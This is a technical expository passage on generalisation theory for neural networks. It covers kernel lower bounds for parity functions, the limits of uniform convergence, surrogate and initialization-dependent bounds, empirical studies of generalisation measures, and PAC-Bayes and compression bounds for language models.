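A short argument shows that some small networks are out of reach for every kernel chosen in advance. Let the inputs be uniformly random lists of d coordinates, each 1 or −1, and let the target be the product of k of them, called a parity. For k = 2 and s = x_i + x_j, three neurons are enough, including one for the constant:

x_i x_j = 1 − ReLU(s + 2) + 2 ReLU(s).

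For larger k, the parity switches between 1 and −1 each time the sum of the chosen coordinates rises by 2, so k + 1 neurons can compute it as a zigzag function of that sum.

Let M be the number of ways to choose the k coordinates, and let g_1, …, g_M be the resulting parities. The product of two different parities has mean zero, and each parity has mean square 1. Take any kernel with K(x, x) ≤ 1 and feature map φ, and let c_j be the average of g_j(x)φ(x) over the inputs. Because the parities are orthonormal, Bessel's inequality gives

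‖c_1‖² + … + ‖c_M‖² ≤ E‖φ(x)‖² ≤ 1.

For at least one parity, ‖c_j‖ is therefore at most 1/√M. If a function w·φ(x) with ‖w‖ = 1 separates that parity with margin γ, then γ is at most the average of g_j(x)(w·φ(x)), which equals w·c_j. Hence γ ≤ 1/√M, so a function equal to the parity needs a norm of at least √M.

For d = 100 and k = 50, M is about 10^29. The margin for the worst parity is then at most 3 × 10^(−15), and a rate of 1/(nγ²) stays above 1 until n exceeds 10^29. The same calculation shows that rougher kernels cannot give every ReLU neuron a small norm when the inputs are high-dimensional. After rescaling the inputs to length 1, each of these parities has a variation norm of at most about 26,000. If every ReLU neuron with a unit weight vector had RKHS norm at most b, every parity would have norm at most 26,000b. So b must be at least √M/26,000, or about 10^10, for every kernel bounded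 by 1.

Counting dimensions also gives a lower bound on the number of examples a kernel method needs. By the representer theorem, a kernel method trained on n inputs can only output linear combinations of n functions, which span at most n dimensions. The squared error of the best combination, averaged over the M parities, is therefore at least 1 − n/M. With fewer than 10^28 examples, this average error is above 0.9, while always predicting 0 gives an error of 1.

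A learner that searches the M small networks for one that fits all the labels needs far less data. With about 7,000 examples, the finite-class theorem for zero training error guarantees an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

This separation assumes noiseless labels, uniform inputs, and a kernel that does not depend on the target parity. It also assumes that the learner searches the whole class, so it does not show that gradient descent would find the right network. Parities of many coordinates are a standard example of a class that statistical query algorithms cannot learn efficiently, and gradient descent, like those algorithms, works with averages over the data.

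For parities of two coordinates, a milder case, M is about d²/2, so a kernel method needs on the order of d² examples to halve the squared error. The variation norm of each parity is at most 6.3√(d+1), so minimising the training loss over a variation ball takes a number of examples proportional to d. But for a margin of 1 and an error of 0.1, the Rademacher bound requires about 63,000d examples, which is fewer than the kernel method needs only when d is above roughly 250,000.

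These results rule out a single RKHS for all the networks, but not an RKHS chosen to suit the target. Every probability distribution over neurons defines a kernel, and a distribution concentrated on the neurons of one network gives that network a small norm. Heeringa and colleagues describe the Barron space as the union of all these RKHSs. For unit weight vectors, the union of their balls of radius B is exactly the variation ball of radius B. The complexity of the variation ball is at most 2B/√n, so choosing the kernel after seeing the data at most doubles the B/√n bound for a kernel fixed in advance.

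## Does the size of the class explain generalisation

Networks with far more weights than training examples often predict new data well. An explanation based on the size of a function class needs four premises:

1. The network's generalisation gap is at most the uniform deviation of some class that contains it.
2. We can bound the complexity of that class from above.
3. The bound is small.
4. The bound rises and falls with the error on new data.

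The generalisation gap is at most the uniform deviation over any class we fix before seeing the data, but this bound is useful only if the deviation is small. The deviation is close to 1 for the class of all functions that a common image classifier can compute, because such networks can fit random labels. A smaller class might have a smaller deviation, and the smallest candidate contains only the functions that training produces on real data.

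### A small gap with a large uniform deviation

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves that even this smallest class can have a uniform deviation close to 1. Its simplest example is a linear classifier. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part, which is unrelated to the label, consists of p independent normal variables, each with variance 32/p, so its squared length is about 32. The weights start at zero, and training adds y_i x_i to them for each of the n examples.

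After training, the signal contributes 4y to the output on every input. On a new input, the noise contributes a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/p). For p = 1,000n this is about 1, so the classifier gets about 4 in 100,000 new inputs wrong. On a training input, the noise contributes about 32 towards the correct label, because the weights contain that input's own noise vector. The margin there is therefore about 36.

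If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the margins become 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. The reversed data set is as likely as the original because normal noise is symmetric.

Suppose we discard any collection of training sets with total probability up to ¼ and keep only the classifiers trained on the rest. For at least half of all draws, both the training set and its reversal remain. The classifier trained on one has an expected risk near 0 but an error of 1 on the other. The uniform deviation is therefore close to 1, and a sharper analysis of the class cannot lower it. The norm-based bound for linear functions also fails. The weights have length about 6√n, the inputs have length about √32 and the margin is 36, so the term 2R̂/γ is about 1.9 for every n.

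Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The two classes were points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of training examples n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a data set as likely as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in this new set. They conjecture that gradient descent finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations around the training inputs.

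The argument depends on the uniform deviation being two-sided. The deviation is large because a good classifier has high empirical error on some data sets, whereas a generalisation guarantee only has to rule out classifiers with low empirical error and high true error. In the linear example, L(f) − L̂(f) is small for every classifier in the reduced class because every L(f) is small, but we cannot use that fact without already knowing that the classifiers generalise. Rademacher complexity bounds the deviation in both directions, so it must be large here. Nagarajan and Kolter also allow that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

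### Analysing a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the class need not contain the trained function. For any other predictor g,

L(f̂) − L̂(f̂) = [L(f̂) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L̂(g)] + [L̂(g) − L̂(f̂)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle bracket, so we can choose a surrogate g from a class with a small uniform deviation. In the linear example, g could be the trained classifier with its noise weights set to zero. We would still have to show that the noise weights do little harm on new inputs, which follows from the calculation of their standard deviation rather than from the size of a class.

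Negrea and colleagues construct a similar example with a less obvious surrogate. Each input is a list of 40 random bits, and the label records whether at most 20 of them are 1. The learner outputs a function that is correct except on inputs outside the training set whose opposite, with every bit flipped, is in the training set. With 1,000 examples, this function is wrong on at most 1,000 of about 1.1 trillion inputs. But the 1,000 opposites are an equally likely training set, and the function learned from them is almost certain to be wrong on all of the original examples, so the uniform deviation is again nearly 1.

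The surrogate discards the first 20 bits of every training input and averages the learner's predictions over all ways of redrawing them. This spreads each error over about a million inputs, with probability about one in a million on each. The class of surrogates then has a small uniform deviation, and the theorem bounds the original learner's expected gap by 0.007, although the true gap is below one in a billion.

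Negrea and colleagues also study linear regression with more features than examples, where the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy labels can still predict well. Their surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the labels with the noise removed. They use uniform convergence to control the surrogate's generalisation gap, but take the extra error from fitting the noise from an earlier direct analysis. They first claimed a result under weaker conditions than that analysis, but withdrew the claim after Alexander Tsigler, a co-author of the earlier analysis, pointed out an error. The surrogate method therefore makes uniform convergence usable for only part of the argument, and neither example is a deep network trained on real data.

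### Classes centred on the starting weights

Another way to shrink the class is to include only weights within a given distance of their starting values. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent normal numbers with variance 1/1,000 has a Frobenius norm of about 32. If training moves it by a Frobenius distance of 1, the trained matrix lies in a ball of radius 1 around the starting matrix. A ball around zero would need a radius of up to 33 to contain it, and so would be much larger.

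For linear functions with one output, the centre of the ball of allowed weights has no effect on the Rademacher complexity. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir) shows that it can matter a great deal when a layer has many outputs. The paper considers functions f(Wx), where f is a fixed 1-Lipschitz function and W is within Frobenius distance 1 of a starting matrix W_0. If W_0 = 0, there is a finite number of examples that is enough for generalisation at every width and input dimension. If W_0 can have a spectral norm of 0.28, no such number exists, because a large enough class can shatter any number of inputs with margin 0.1.

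In the construction, W_0 turns the i-th input into a code for the number i. The change W − W_0 adds a second code, the same for every input, that represents the whole list of labels. The function f then looks up the i-th label in the list. A small change to W can change every label because W_0 already distinguishes the inputs.

A similar construction works when f is convex, although it needs exponentially many outputs. Stochastic gradient descent then provably learns the class. After n examples, its expected loss is on average within 1/√n of the best in the class, so 100 examples are enough for an accuracy of 0.1. But for every n, the uniform deviation stays bounded away from zero if the layer is large enough, so the size of the class cannot explain why the algorithm learns well.

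Ordinary activations act on each neuron separately, which rules out this particular lookup function. For one hidden layer with a smooth activation, Magen and Shamir prove a bound that does not depend on the width or the input dimension. Suppose the activation's slope and second derivative are at most 1, the output weights have length at most 1, the initial weight matrix has spectral norm 2, and training moves it by at most 2. About 22,500 examples then reduce the Rademacher complexity to 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Magen and Shamir leave open whether the bound requires a smooth activation.

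### Values below 1 for shallow networks

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, removed the smoothness condition for one hidden layer. They measure the change in the weights by

κ = |u_1|·‖w_1 − w_1⁰‖ + … + |u_m|·‖w_m − w_m⁰‖,

where w_j⁰ is the starting weight vector of neuron j and u_j its output weight. This is the path norm with the starting weights subtracted. For inputs of length at most 1 and an activation with slope at most 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most

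(‖u‖·s + C·κ)/√n,

where ‖u‖ and κ take their largest values in the class. Here s is the root-mean-square length of the hidden layer's output at the starting weights, and C grows only like √(ln m). The first term allows for any choice of output weights on top of the random starting neurons. The second allows for the neurons' movement.

The path norm κ can be much smaller than the product of Frobenius norms used in earlier bounds. If 10,000 neurons have output weights of 1/100 and only one neuron moves, by a distance of 1, then κ is 0.01 but the product is 1. A lower bound for ReLU networks shows that the path-norm bound is tight up to a logarithmic factor when the class allows enough movement.

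Lei and Xie evaluated their bound, with all its constants, on two tasks: telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST (13,007 training images) and telling airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The network widths ranged from 64 to 262,144 on MNIST and from 64 to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. Of the bounds on the generalisation gap that they compared, only theirs was below 1 at every width. The widest MNIST network has about 268 million weights, over 20,000 times the number of training examples.

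But random guessing has an error rate of ½ on these tasks, so the guarantee is better than guessing only if the training loss and the bound on the gap add up to less than ½. Training also stopped after 20 passes through the MNIST data or 50 through CIFAR-10, or earlier if the training error fell below 0.1. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer.

### Complexity of an optimiser's updates

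Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, proposed a way to adjust Rademacher complexity to the training algorithm. They hold the network's weights fixed and consider every update u that an optimiser could make from its next batch of b examples. Their directional complexity is

E sup over u of |(1/b) · (s_1 ξ_1·u + … + s_b ξ_b·u)|,

where ξ_i is the gradient of the loss on example i minus the average gradient over the whole distribution. This measures how strongly random variation between examples can affect progress along the possible updates. Twice its value bounds the expected error in the estimated slope, even though the optimiser chooses its update from the same batch. With a limit on the curvature of the loss, this gives a guaranteed decrease in expected loss after one step.

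Rana and colleagues computed this complexity exactly for a regression network with three weights and four possible data points, comparing stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update. In six settings, the optimiser with the lower mean complexity late in training also had the lower mean loss. They had picked these settings from preliminary runs partly because the two rankings agreed, which weakens the evidence, but they then confirmed the agreement in 1,024 new pairs of runs per setting.

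They also used an estimate of the complexity to switch between Adam and stochastic gradient descent while fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. After 100 updates, the loss was 1.09 with switching, 1.17 with Adam alone and 1.29 with stochastic gradient descent alone. Switching required at least 256 extra evaluations of the model every ten updates.

The directional complexity describes a single step, so it does not bound the final network's generalisation gap. The guarantee for expected loss also assumes fresh examples at that step, whereas most networks see their training examples many times.

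### Whether the measures follow the error

A bound that is far too large could still be informative if it ranked networks correctly. In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested their spectral complexity R in this way. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, then divided each training margin by Rs/√n, where s is the root-mean-square length of the inputs and n is the number of training examples. Larger normalised margins mean a smaller bound.

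The normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones, as they should be. They were also larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, the harder data set. During training, the product of spectral norms rose together with the gap between training and test error. The comparison was less convincing for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Its margins looked almost like those for random labels on CIFAR-10, yet networks trained on CIFAR-100 predict far better than chance.

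The spectral bound can also grow with the training set even as the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, using one example per update, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. As a result, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a related one grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as many examples would make the test error about 3.3 times smaller and the bounds at least 6.6 times larger. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

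*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. The networks differed in common training settings, such as width, depth and learning rate, and the study checked how often each measure ranked two networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. Many norm-based measures did poorly. The product of spectral norms was strongly negatively correlated with the gap, so networks with larger values tended to generalise better. The best measures overall were based on how much random or worst-case change in the weights a network could tolerate before its training error rose.

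An average over many comparisons can hide consistent failures, so *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) examines individual environments, meaning controlled changes to the training settings. It covers 24 measures and 1.6 million ranking evaluations on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For every measure, there was at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were reliable in 90% of environments on SVHN alone, but none was robust across both data sets.

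*Position* (2025) adds that small changes to training can change how a measure behaves even when they barely affect the network's predictions. For example, the choice of learning rate or variant of gradient descent can determine whether the path norm rises or falls as the training set grows.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be tight for all distributions and algorithms when the model is overparameterised. Suppose a network fits 1,000 examples. Under one distribution, its predictions are correct everywhere, so its expected risk is 0. Under another, the labels outside the training set come from coin flips, so its expected risk is about ½. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the bound is too. If it is large enough to hold in the second case, it is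 loose by about ½ in the first. A measure that predicts the generalisation gap well therefore has to rely on assumptions about the data or the algorithm.

### Excess capacity

These comparisons use networks as trained. In *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) instead asked how far they could shrink the class before the test error rose. They call the unneeded part excess capacity.

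Graf and colleagues first extended the spectral bound to residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output, and improved it for convolutions. The earlier bound treats a convolution as a large matrix that repeats each filter at every image location. For a 3 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 image, this makes the (2,1)-norm at least 341 times larger than when the filter is measured once. They prove one bound that depends mainly on such norms, and another that depends mainly on the number of weights and only logarithmically on the norms.

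They then trained an 18-layer residual network on three data sets, without data augmentation or batch normalisation. In the restricted runs, they limited each layer's Lipschitz constant and its distance from the starting weights. After every 15th update, they moved the weights back towards the nearest values that satisfied both limits. For each data set, the table gives the strictest limits that left the test error no higher than without them.

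| Data set | Limits | Norm-based bound | Weight-count bound | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 10 billion | 880 | 0% | 24% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Strict | 180 million | 780 | 6% | 21% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 170 billion | 930 | 0% | 54% | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | Strict | 260 million | 790 | 36% | 52% | 0.16 |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 45 trillion | 1,100 | 0% | 62% | 0.62 |
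| Tiny ImageNet | Strict | 890 million | 890 | 41% | 62% | 0.21 |

The limits reduced the norm-based bound by a factor of about 56 on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. They also reduced the difference in the bound between the easiest and hardest data sets from a factor of 4,500 to a factor of 5. Graf and colleagues conclude that harder tasks mostly lead training to use more capacity than it needs. They chose the limits using the test data, which is reasonable for finding out what is possible but makes the test errors slightly optimistic.

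The norm-based bound ranks all six networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps. This is a better result than in the large comparisons, but six networks is a small sample, and the weight-count bound misorders only one pair. Both bounds are also vacuous in every row, since the complexity they bound cannot exceed ½.

In the table, the limits reduced the gap on CIFAR-100 from 0.54 to 0.16, but almost all of this reduction came from a higher training error. The test error fell by only two percentage points. A measure can therefore track the gap closely and still be a poor guide to which network predicts better.

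### PAC-Bayes bounds

The smallest guarantees for large networks come from methods that do not measure a class at all. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised network, which draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Before seeing the data, we fix another distribution P over the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

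where L(Q) and L̂(Q) are the average expected and training risks of networks drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, and measures how far Q has moved from P. It takes the place of ln N in the finite-class bound.

If P adds normal noise with standard deviation τ to the starting weights and Q adds it to the trained weights, the divergence is the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by 2τ². For a distance of 10 and τ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000. The bound is therefore small for a network that stays near its starting weights and still fits the data when noise is added to its weights. Measures of this tolerance to noise also predicted generalisation well in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues.

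In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy optimised Q to make the bound small. They trained a network with 600 hidden neurons to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 examples. The divergence was about 5,100, whereas the logarithm of the number of 32-bit weight settings is over 10 million. A slightly sharper form of the theorem guaranteed an error rate of at most 16%, and the randomised network's test error was about 3%. For random labels, where generalisation is impossible, the same method gave a vacuous bound of 1.35.

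The guarantee applies only to the noisy network. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds for the original, noiseless classifiers are also nearly vacuous in their examples. They suggest that adding noise or compressing a network may remove the small fluctuations that make uniform convergence fail. This would explain why bounds for modified networks can be so much smaller, but not why the unmodified network generalises equally well.

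### Compression and language models

A compression bound replaces ln N in the finite-class bound with about c·ln 2, where c is the length in bits of the trained network's description. With n = 50,000, a guarantee of 0.1 requires a description of at most about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes, which is very short for a network.

Language models are trained on much more data, which helps offset their size. For a compressed GPT-2 model, Lotfi and colleagues obtained an upper bound on the expected loss of about 12.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.6 bits. Their bound treats whole documents as the independent examples. Later bounds treat each token as an example and use a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows every token to depend on the ones before it.

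Compute-optimal training uses roughly 20 tokens per weight. If each weight takes 4 bits, the description has 0.2 bits per token, and the gap in next-token error is at most √(0.2 × 0.693 / 2) ≈ 0.26. The same calculation gave a bound of 15 for an image classifier with a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 examples. Most of the drop in the bound comes from having more examples than weights.

This estimate is the same for every model size, but larger language models tend to generalise better. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) addresses this difference with a bound on the generalisation gap. The bound depends on the number of weights per token, the variance of the loss, and the error introduced by storing the weights in fewer bits. Along the compute-optimal path, the number of weights per token stays constant while the other two fall with model size.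 The bound therefore shrinks as models grow, even though their function classes become larger.

The token-level bounds guarantee less than generalisation as it is usually defined. They compare the training loss with the expected loss on a newly drawn next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text. A model could meet this guarantee and still do badly on contexts unlike those it was trained on.
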